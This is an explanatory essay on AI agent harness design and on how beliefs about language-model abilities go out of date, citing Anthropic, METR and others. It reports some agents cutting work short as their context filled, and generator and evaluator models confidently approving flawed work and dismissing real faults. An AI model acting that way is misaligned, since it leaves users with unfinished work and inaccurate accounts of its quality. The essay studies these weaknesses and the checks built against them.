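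Anthropic published the first version in November 2025, in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson of Anthropic explained it in a 2026 talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. One agent turned a request, such as one for a clone of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file and a script for starting the application. In each later session, an agent read the progress file, checked that the application still ran, built one feature, tested it in a browser and saved the code. Each of these sessions started with an empty context window, so the agent used the files to learn what had already been done.

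The fresh starts were partly a remedy for a fault in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic was using. As its context window filled, the model began to wrap up unfinished work. Developers call this behaviour *context anxiety*. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for the same model. According to *The model that learned to worry*, an account of Cognition's findings, Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts near what it treated as the end of its context window, and it consistently underestimated how much room it had left.

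The usual remedy for a full context window is *compaction*, in which the model summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues from the summary. Rajasekaran found that Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety could persist after compaction. A *context reset* instead starts a new agent with an empty window and a file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

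Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when the company later ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5. Rajasekaran, who wrote more cautiously that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed it, dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls the old resets "dead weight" and warns that leftovers like these can hold a newer model back.

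Anthropic's staff disagree on when the fault disappeared. In the talk, Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said that it went away with Opus 4.6. None of these accounts includes a count of how often any model stopped early, so they can't settle the question. Sonnet and Opus are also separate product lines, and Opus is more capable and expensive, so some of the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 may come from choosing a stronger model rather than a newer one.

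Researchers outside Anthropic measured the behaviour on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles in *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026). They used a panel of language models to find reasoning in which a model claimed that a puzzle exceeded its limits. Such claims accounted for 73.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's and 41.6% of Kimi K2 Thinking's, even though every puzzle fitted well within the limits. So the fault wasn't unique to Claude, and some of the failures Apple's researchers saw on the same puzzle were probably of this kind.

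Sonnet 4.5's share was only 10.7%, which seems to conflict with what Anthropic and Cognition saw. But a puzzle uses far less of the context window than hours of programming, so the test may not have filled enough of it for Sonnet 4.5 to start hurrying.

Igbinedion and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how many tokens each solution had required. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning showed context anxiety and 19% too low when it didn't. The researchers think that overestimating makes a model give up. But they asked for the estimate afterwards, so a model might equally have given a high figure because it had already written that the puzzle was too long. Their training experiment is more informative. Training a model on correct solutions that contained no such claims reduced its context anxiety by more than half. Since a little extra training weakened the habit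 this much, it could easily disappear between two releases.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

For Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran built a harness with three agents. The *planner* expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It left out most technical details, since a mistake in them would have carried over into everything that followed. The *generator* wrote the code in *sprints*, one feature at a time. The *evaluator* clicked through the running application in a browser as a user would. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished feature had to do. If the result fell short on any criterion, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

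The evaluator was separate because models judge their own work leniently. Agents confidently praised what they had made even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show definitively whether the work is good.

The separate evaluator was also a language model, and at first it was lenient too. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that a person would have made differently, then rewrote its prompt. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even so, making a separate evaluator strict was far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Prabaker added that the team had tried showing the evaluator the generator's reasoning but preferred not to, because the generator's misplaced confidence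 could carry over to the evaluator.

Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to make a program for designing retro video games. According to the blog post *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (2026), signed "Bob", the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness's program made playable games, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

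This is good evidence that the harness was worth having for that request, but less good evidence that the single agent was incapable of it. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times. If it had only a 10% chance of producing a working game each time, the chance of at least one success would have been

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%.

But someone would then have had to try all 22 programs to find the one that worked, which is the evaluator's job in the harness.

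### Removing one part at a time

The three-agent harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran first tried to simplify it by cutting it back radically while adding some new ideas. The results were worse than the original's, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and checked the result each time. By contrast, Anthropic later cut most of Claude Code's system prompt at once.

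Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and Rajasekaran removed the sprints because Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could stay on track for longer. The generator then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program without anyone dividing up the job for it.

The planner stayed because without it, the generator started building straight from the short request and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but it now checked the application after the build instead of after every sprint. On easier tasks, Opus 4.6 did well enough alone that the evaluator only added cost. On tasks at the edge of the model's ability, the evaluator still found serious gaps. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't record.

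| Part of the harness | Weakness it made up for | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Stopping early as the context filled | Yes | No | No |
| One feature at a time | Losing track of a long job | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner | Attempting too little | No, the user wrote the description | Yes | Yes |
| Separate evaluator | Approving its own flawed work | No | After each sprint | After the build |

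The evidence is less clear-cut than the table makes it look. Rajasekaran describes no run of Opus 4.5 with the planner and evaluator but without sprints, so Opus 4.5 may not have needed sprints either. The detailed results come from a handful of runs, judged by Rajasekaran and an evaluator that Rajasekaran had tuned to agree with those judgments. The music program cost $124 and the game maker about $200, but they are different products, so the difference doesn't measure what the simpler harness saved. Prabaker also said that the evaluator's scores aren't very comparable across products. Every model was Anthropic's, so another company's model might still need sprints or resets.

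Removing one part at a time is a sound method, but it can mislead when parts affect each other. If two parts guard against the same mistake, removing either one does no harm, and a developer may conclude that neither is needed. Parts can also depend on each other. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a harness that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of office, web and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. The researchers then removed one group of parts at a time.

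| Harness | Average score | Loss from the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.8 | – |
| Without the added prompts | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Without the added skills | 75.5 | 5.3 |
| Without the added scripts | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Original harness | 72.4 | 8.4 |

The three separate losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the whole gain. Some of the parts evidently work better together, so a developer can't work out what each one contributes by adding up the losses.

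### The same memory set-up on three models

Anthropic also kept one part of a harness fixed and changed the model on BrowseComp, a test in which an agent has to find information by searching the web. Each model used compaction when its context window filled up, so its success depended partly on what it kept in its summaries. Anthropic reports scores of 43% for Sonnet 4.5, 68% for Opus 4.5 and 84% for Opus 4.6.

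Some of the rise may come from the newer models being better at searching, rather than from better summaries. But Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it, while Opus 4.5 made use of the extra room. A developer who had tested compaction only on Sonnet 4.5 could reasonably have concluded that a larger budget was useless. That would have been true of Sonnet 4.5, but the model could still benefit from outside memory. On a related test, BrowseComp-Plus, its score rose from 60.4% to 67.2% when it could save notes in a folder.

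Anthropic illustrates the change with the game Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files of notes, including two nearly identical ones on caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had 10 files, which included lessons from its defeats, and had won three gym badges.

The harness still matters for newer models. In another of Anthropic's BrowseComp tests, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when every search result went straight into its context window, and 61.6% when it had a tool for writing code to filter the results first. The lower-scoring setup followed engineers' common assumption that the model should read everything its tools returned.

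### Chains and tools that other developers removed

LangChain, a popular software library for building on language models, was at first mostly a way to connect prompts in fixed sequences called chains. One prompt might ask the model for a search query, the next for a summary of the results and the last for an answer. The developer chose these steps in advance because early models couldn't reliably plan their own. With version 1.0, in October 2025, LangChain moved its older features into a separate package, langchain-classic. The company's migration guide lists chains among those features.

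This fits the idea that fixed steps became unnecessary once models could plan, but it isn't clear-cut. The same clean-up removed search and indexing features that have little to do with planning. According to the newsletter *Harness engineering when reasoning is exponential*, LangChain also acknowledged that developers had wanted more control than its chains gave them, which would have been a problem with any model. The developers of the coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied wrote the basic loop themselves, without LangChain or any similar framework.

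The hosting company Vercel has an internal agent, d0, that answers questions about company data by writing database queries. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that Vercel replaced d0's original 18 specialised tools with a single tool for running commands, which let Claude Opus 4.5 look through the files that describe the data. On a test of only five questions, the agent went from four correct answers to five, and it ran 3.5 times as fast. Vercel also says that too many tools confuse a model. If so, the 18 tools may have been a mistake from the start, and removing them might have helped an older model too.

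GitHub also reduced the number of tools that its Copilot agent has to consider, but it did so by adding a component that its engineers now have to maintain. Before the model starts, this component compares the user's request with a description of every tool and picks the ones most likely to be useful.

### Whether harness work shrinks or moves

In the same article, Rajasekaran argued that the range of useful harness designs moves rather than shrinks as models improve, because a better model makes it worth building harnesses for harder tasks. Bob agreed, but doubted that a harness costing 22 times as much as a single agent was relevant to most people who run agents. Bob's own sessions cost $1 to $5 each and run more than 30 times a day, so small improvements to the average session matter more than an impressive demonstration.

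*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the two views because it compares the same ten models in a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and a much fuller one, OpenCode. All the models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and ran with reasoning switched off.

As models improved, the fuller harness helped less with repairing known faults in existing software. Its advantage fell from 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. That is a change of only ten tasks out of 300, so chance could explain much of it, but public results on a similar test show the same pattern. Another full harness, OpenHands, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4. There were fewer failures left to fix with Claude Sonnet 4, but OpenHands also removed a smaller share of them, about 16% compared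 with 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When the models had to rebuild whole programs from scratch, however, only the strongest consistently benefited from OpenCode, which raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. The weaker models apparently couldn't make good use of the extra tools. Each view is therefore right about one kind of task. On familiar repairs, the harness mostly made up for weaknesses and became less useful as they disappeared, while on harder projects a model had to be good enough to benefit from it.

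Hu and colleagues also added parts to the minimal harness one at a time. Adding specialised helper agents, which studied how the original program behaved and tested the new one against it, raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Rajasekaran found something similar with the evaluator, but Hu and colleagues used other companies' models and 200 tasks. Compressing the context lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the models needed later. Replacing resets with compaction may therefore lower scores on some tasks, even if the model no longer stops early.

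A weakness can also return with a different task or harness. *AutoLab* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and three other recent models to keep making programs faster. In mini-SWE-agent, the models tended to hand in their work too soon and needed an added prompt telling them to persist. The cause was probably mini-SWE-agent's design, which was meant for single repairs rather than continuous improvement, and not context anxiety. But a developer who had removed every safeguard against stopping early would have had the same problem again.

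Codex's codebase nearly doubled in size in the three months before July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues, and that of Mistral's harness grew by 77%. This suggests that there is still plenty of work to do on harnesses, but not that models need more help, because much of Codex's growth was in features such as voice, plug-ins and a reviewer that approves risky actions.

Anthropic has tried to make future changes easier. Its engineers originally ran each agent, its files and its tools in a single *container*, an isolated space on a server, partly because earlier models couldn't manage several at once. Later models could, and the single container became a problem because a crash lost the whole session. The company's hosted service, described in *Scaling Managed Agents*, now keeps the session record, the harness and the workspace separate, so engineers can replace one without rebuilding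 the others.

The same redesign made one protection stricter. Code written by Claude used to run in the same place as the passwords and access keys it needed for other services. The obvious precaution, limiting what each key allows, relies on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with a limited key, and that guess becomes less safe as Claude improves. Anthropic therefore moved the keys to where the code can't reach them.

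## Practitioners who changed their minds, and studies of how well users judge models

Before a team deletes a rule from a prompt or removes part of a harness, somebody has to decide that an old belief about the model is wrong. A few practitioners have left dated records of their views before and after such a decision. They are unusual, because most people who change their minds about a tool never write it down. Studies that compare users' judgements with measurements better show how reliable those judgements are.

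### Andrej Karpathy on coding agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. But he wanted an agent that could do the work of an employee or an intern, and said that people don't use agents that way because "they just don't work". For instance, he said, they couldn't operate a computer well enough or remember what someone had told them. He expected these problems to take about a decade to solve.

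Karpathy's own work changed within weeks. In November he did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, and in December the reverse, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. On 26 February 2026 Willison quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes one of the experiences behind this view. Karpathy asked an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard, and it finished in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. He thought the job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

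The reversal was smaller than it sounds. According to the first Decoder headline, he had called agents "useless", but he hadn't. In February he also described the older agents more harshly than he had in October, and in November those agents were already doing a fifth of his coding. His new opinion is about coding, so it doesn't contradict his estimate that agents able to do everything an employee does are a decade away.

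The change in how he worked is better evidence than an impression, but he may also have become more skilled at using agents. Another programmer noticed an improvement at about the same time. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, this programmer estimated that agents helped with 20% of their coding effort in August and about 60% after the models improved in December and January. Both programmers gave rough figures from memory.

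In January, Karpathy warned that agents' errors were now subtle and conceptual, and that anyone whose code mattered should watch the agents "like a hawk". He later said that he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected the model, and that he trusted it more and more. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes this later statement as a sign that agents now work. It could mean that the model made fewer mistakes, or that Karpathy was checking less.

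### nostalgebraist on larger models

The blogger nostalgebraist wrote *larger language models may disappoint you*, a long argument about GPT-3, in July 2021 and published it with corrections that November. In it, nostalgebraist accepted that bigger models would keep getting better at predicting text, and that predicting text perfectly would require a large share of all human abilities, but disputed that any affordable increase in size would make models much smarter.

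Part of the argument is about how to measure what a model can do. With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out, or making a model 500 times larger had added very little. A base model also imitates writers' mistakes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it can't give the right one. To find out whether a model can do a task, nostalgebraist recommended training it on that task, much as researchers put food at the end of a maze to see whether a mouse can get through it.

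The July draft said that no one knew how capable GPT-3 really was. In November nostalgebraist called this wrong because the draft had overlooked a March paper on P-tuning, a method that uses training to find a good prompt. P-tuning had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, though nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. In November nostalgebraist also corrected the claim that abilities grow gradually, with GPT-3's arithmetic as the only known exception. Preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks on which scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

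The post's claim about prompts held up well, because instruction tuning soon brought out abilities that users had struggled to reach through prompts. The post also predicted that GPT-4 would make the same senseless mistakes as GPT-3, only less often. This was broadly right, as GPT-4's uneven results on shift ciphers showed.

The prediction about reasoning failed. nostalgebraist expected larger models to remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of it, but models have since proved theorems that had been open for years. The post was about making the same kind of model bigger, and much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, so the claim may still be true of size alone. But a reader who used it to predict what OpenAI's models could do would have been badly wrong.

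nostalgebraist already had plenty of experience with language models. nostalgebraist ran a blogging bot that had written 80,138 posts, and had read tens of thousands of samples from models of several sizes. Moving the bot from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion made almost no noticeable difference. This experience was good preparation for judging slightly larger base models, but it didn't show what a different kind of training could do.

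### A sceptical prediction that came true

Before GPT-4 came out, Gary Marcus made what he called "seven dark predictions" about it. He returned to them three years after ChatGPT's release in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*. He had expected GPT-4 to make foolish errors that nobody could fully predict, to reason unreliably about the physical, psychological and mathematical world, and to produce fluent hallucinations (convincing false statements).

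Marcus was grading his own predictions, but other people's tests support him on GPT-4. The model got many three-digit multiplications wrong and failed most disguised Blocksworld problems. His prediction about hallucinations also fits some later models, including GPT-5.4, which often failed to clearly reject Arena's nonsense questions.

Marcus's prediction about mathematical reasoning was right for GPT-4, the model he made it about, but it would be wrong for the best models of late 2026. His prediction of a "significant number" of stupid errors is hard to prove wrong because he didn't say how many that was. A model with many millions of users could make a significant number of errors while being right almost every time.

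### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best evidence that experienced users can misjudge AI comes from a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

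| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. Their everyday work gave them little chance to learn that difference, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and doesn't find out how long it would have taken the other way.

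Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said working with AI took less effort. That might explain why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

The developers in the study knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had strict standards, which made it harder for AI to help. Becker and colleagues write that AI might speed people up on small new projects, and that future models might do so even in this setting.

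### How long the slowdown result stayed current

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
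| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something had changed since early 2025 is somewhat better. Assuming the results are independent, each later estimate is a little over two standard errors from the original one, a gap that is unlikely to be chance alone. But the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who didn't.

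METR thinks the new estimates understate AI's benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, so those 90% savings were not in the data. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

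METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The first trial's finding that AI slowed developers down was therefore doubtful for current tools about eight months after the trial ended. The original paper's title included "Early-2025 AI", but people who repeated the finding often left out the date.

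The update spread slowly and not always accurately. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes seeing the original result "all over the place" but coming across the February update only later. In April, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were now citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

Later estimates are higher but rely on stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

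Surveys can't settle the matter either. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it tempting to do quick jobs that hardly matter, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one.

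Asked to look back to March 2025, the survey's respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The developers in the 2025 trial had similarly believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed. The people and the questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong, but the similarity between the two sets of self-reports is little evidence that they were right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 result or become too cautious because of it.

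### What people infer from one answer

Users also have to guess what a model can do from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they make this guess. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

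For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change it. The model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People who see a model fail at a simple question tend to doubt that it can manage a harder one, but they infer little from seeing it succeed at the simple one.

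The team then used these predictions to check whether real models succeed where people would expect them to. They scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much the model's wrong answers count. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it corresponds to an α of 99. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

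| Model | User who needs to be 50% sure | User who needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models for the less cautious user and the lowest for the more cautious one. The 99% setting, which represents the more cautious user, puts almost all the weight on questions the model gets wrong, and people were a little more likely to expect GPT-4 to get those right. People can form this mistaken expectation after seeing a model answer a similar question correctly. Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem.

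The difference at the 99% setting is small, and it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted rather than actual beliefs, so it is weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users. The finding that wrong answers have more influence is more relevant to outdated beliefs, because it suggests that one memorable failure could discourage someone from using a model for a whole group of tasks. But participants judged a single model, so the study doesn't show how people carry their beliefs over to its successor.

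### What a new release does to experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing that expert intuition is often flawed, and Gary Klein for showing how good it can be. In 2009 they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found that they mostly agreed. They wrote that intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to provide cues that predict what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, but no amount of practice lets a trader sense which shares will rise.

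A single model is a fairly regular environment. Its answers vary by chance, but so do poker hands, and Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular enough for people to develop skill because good players learn the odds. How much feedback people get depends on which belief they hold. Someone who thinks a model can't write a certain program can ask for it and run the result, but someone who thinks AI saves time gets hardly any feedback, as the METR trial found.

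After a new release, users mainly lack practice. The new model has regularities too, but nobody has had time to learn them. Users can easily overlook this because an intuition formed on the old model feels no different from a reliable one. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how well a person's information fits together rather than how good it is. Years of consistent experience with older models can therefore make someone very sure about a model they have barely used.

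People predicting future models also lack regular patterns to learn from. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Karpathy based his estimate of a decade on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field, and said that averaging it out "just feels like a decade to me". By his own count in the same interview, he had lived through two or three shifts that changed the whole field, which is very few examples from which to learn when the next one will come.

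### Why old beliefs stay in use

Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he was infecting them because he didn't wash his hands. A developer's actions can similarly seem to confirm a belief about a model. A developer who thinks a model can't do a task won't give it that task, and so never sees it succeed. A developer who adds a workaround to every prompt credits the workaround for the good answers.

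Leaving a workaround alone can also be sensible. It usually uses a few extra tokens, while removing it takes time to test and may break something customers depend on. The Claude Code team found its outdated rules by searching its whole prompt for them, which few teams have a strong reason to do.

Old advice also stays online, usually without a warning that it was written for another model. Papers keep citing old results too, such as those on Blocksworld, and a reader who follows the citation finds a sound study of a model that hardly anyone still uses.

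Many people also form their opinions on weaker models without knowing it. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older model than most users would expect. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which dates it to the time of GPT-4o. He quoted Karpathy's observation that this free voice mode makes mistakes on very simple questions, while OpenAI's most expensive Codex model can spend an hour competently restructuring software. Users of the two products may each describe theirs accurately and still disagree completely about what "AI" can do.

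Using language models seems to change more minds than arguing about them does. Antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote that most sceptical programmers had started using the models once the code was good enough to be worth the trouble, even though the models still made mistakes. People may also forget that they ever thought otherwise, which would leave them little reason to expect another surprise. Gwern mocked researchers for coming to treat GPT-3's results as boringly obvious, as if nobody had ever doubted that larger models would be better.

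### Specific and general beliefs

One reliable success refutes the belief that a model can't do a particular task, as Gwern's rule about sampling implies. More general beliefs can survive many such successes. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study of chain-of-thought prompting, lists several in *Six intuitions about large language models*. He expected larger models trained on more data to keep getting better at predicting text, and some abilities to appear suddenly, in ways nobody could predict from smaller models. He also thought models needed time to work through hard problems.

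The belief that models should be given time to think has held up very well, since reasoning models are built on it. But Wei recommended giving them that time by putting worked reasoning in the prompt, which newer models mostly don't need.

His discussion of examples includes a belief that proved wrong sooner. One study found that GPT-3 did almost as well when the examples in its prompt had random labels, which suggested that models used examples only to learn the format and the possible answers. Researchers then swapped the labels, so that "positive" meant negative and "negative" meant positive. Small models were unaffected, but the largest ones followed the swapped labels, so they must have been learning from the labels, and the GPT-3 study had been a poor guide to stronger models.

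But general beliefs can go out of date too. nostalgebraist's claim that larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't is as broad as anything Wei wrote. Wei's belief about scale had better support because it rested on measured curves, like the one OpenAI used to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text. nostalgebraist relied on impressions of text from a handful of models.

General beliefs also last partly because fewer findings could prove them wrong. A developer who knows that new abilities can appear without warning can't tell from that whether this month's model still needs a rule against writing comments. That takes a specific belief, which will be much easier to check later if the developer records the model's name, the date and a test to rerun.

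## How quickly beliefs expire

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed context resets, came out on 29 September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which according to Anthropic didn't need them, came out on 24 November, so the belief that Claude needs context resets went out of date after eight weeks. People have believed since GPT-3 in 2020 that models can't multiply long numbers without writing out the steps, and this was still true of the leading models of 2025.

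Nobody seems to have measured how long practitioners' beliefs about language models usually take to go out of date. The closest published attempt, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), audits 40 studies and measures how old the tested models were when each study appeared. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and the paper doesn't estimate how quickly claims expire.

### Measuring a belief's lifetime

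A *belief lifetime* is the time from a dated statement of a belief to the release of the first public model whose result on the same test contradicts it. Measuring it requires choosing a statement, test, pass mark and model, and each choice can greatly change the measured lifetime.

People restate popular beliefs, so how long a belief lasted depends partly on which statement you count from. The Arizona State University group behind PlanBench wrote in June 2022 that language models couldn't plan, and LeCun said much the same in March 2024. If the belief expired with the release of o1-preview in September 2024, it lasted 27 months from the first statement, or six months from the second.

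The pass mark matters just as much. The best model before o1-preview solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. The belief was therefore out of date before o1-preview came out if the pass mark is 50%, but only once it came out if the pass mark is 90%.

Scoring can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argues that this explains many of the abilities that seem to appear all at once in larger models. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right in addition problems. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right 80% of the time. It will get the whole sum right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A second model that gets each digit right 95% of the time will get 77% of sums right. A tester who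 marks only whole sums, with a pass mark of 50%, will report that the ability appeared between the two models. This scoring is fair if the user needs exact sums, but the tester has to use it for every model.

The settings have to stay the same too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules that have exceptions, such as the terms of an insurance policy. An earlier version of the paper reported that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on one section, but several of its results for leading models did not replicate six weeks later, although no company had announced a new version. The researchers then found that none of their published scripts could have produced the GPT-5.4 figure, because it depended on a reduced reasoning setting that none of the scripts used. Nobody can now tell whether the failures disappeared because the model changed or because the test did.

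Researchers rarely test every release, so they may not know which model first passed a given test. Deng's tests of o1 in 2024 suggested that models couldn't reliably multiply numbers of more than nine digits. Mohsenvand's tests refuted this in October 2026, but an earlier model might already have managed it. The belief therefore stayed true for at most about two years, and possibly much less.

### Ten beliefs and a median

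The table dates papers by their first preprint and measures lifetimes in calendar months. Hardly anyone who stated these beliefs specified a passing score, so the ones used here were chosen afterwards.

| Belief | Test and pass mark | Stated | First known model to pass | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt should look like the start of a document | People prefer answers to plain requests over GPT-3's answers to few-shot prompts | July 2020 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 18 |
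| Models need "Let's think step by step" for maths | The phrase adds under 5 points on GSM8K | May 2022 | Mathstral, July 2024 | 26 |
| Models answer nonsense questions seriously | Hofstadter and Bender's questions, with no special prompt | June 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 |
| Models can't plan | 90% of ordinary Blocksworld problems | June 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 27 |
| Models won't get far in mathematics | Half of the 2024 AIME | January 2023 | OpenAI's o1 models, September 2024 | 20 |
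| Written steps won't let models multiply long numbers | Half of five-digit multiplications | May 2023 | OpenAI's o1 models, September 2024 | 16 |
| Long agent runs need context resets | No early stopping without resets | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 |
| Models can't multiply long numbers without working | Half of long multiplications | May 2020 | None by 2025 | Over 55 |
| Models do better when the right answer is likely text | Equal accuracy on likely and unlikely answers | September 2023 | None by October 2024 | Over 13 |
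| Leading models make mistakes in basic arithmetic | All of 20 sums with 300 digits | February 2026 | None by October 2026 | Over 8 |

Some of these entries are uncertain. The ChatGPT entry rests on one commenter's report. Prabaker said that context anxiety ended with Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, which would mean the belief lasted just over 18 weeks instead of eight. The table omits several well-known cases because nobody has repeated the test under comparable conditions. Cheng and Ling's sliding puzzles, for instance, were easier in one respect than the ones GPT-5-Thinking had mostly failed.

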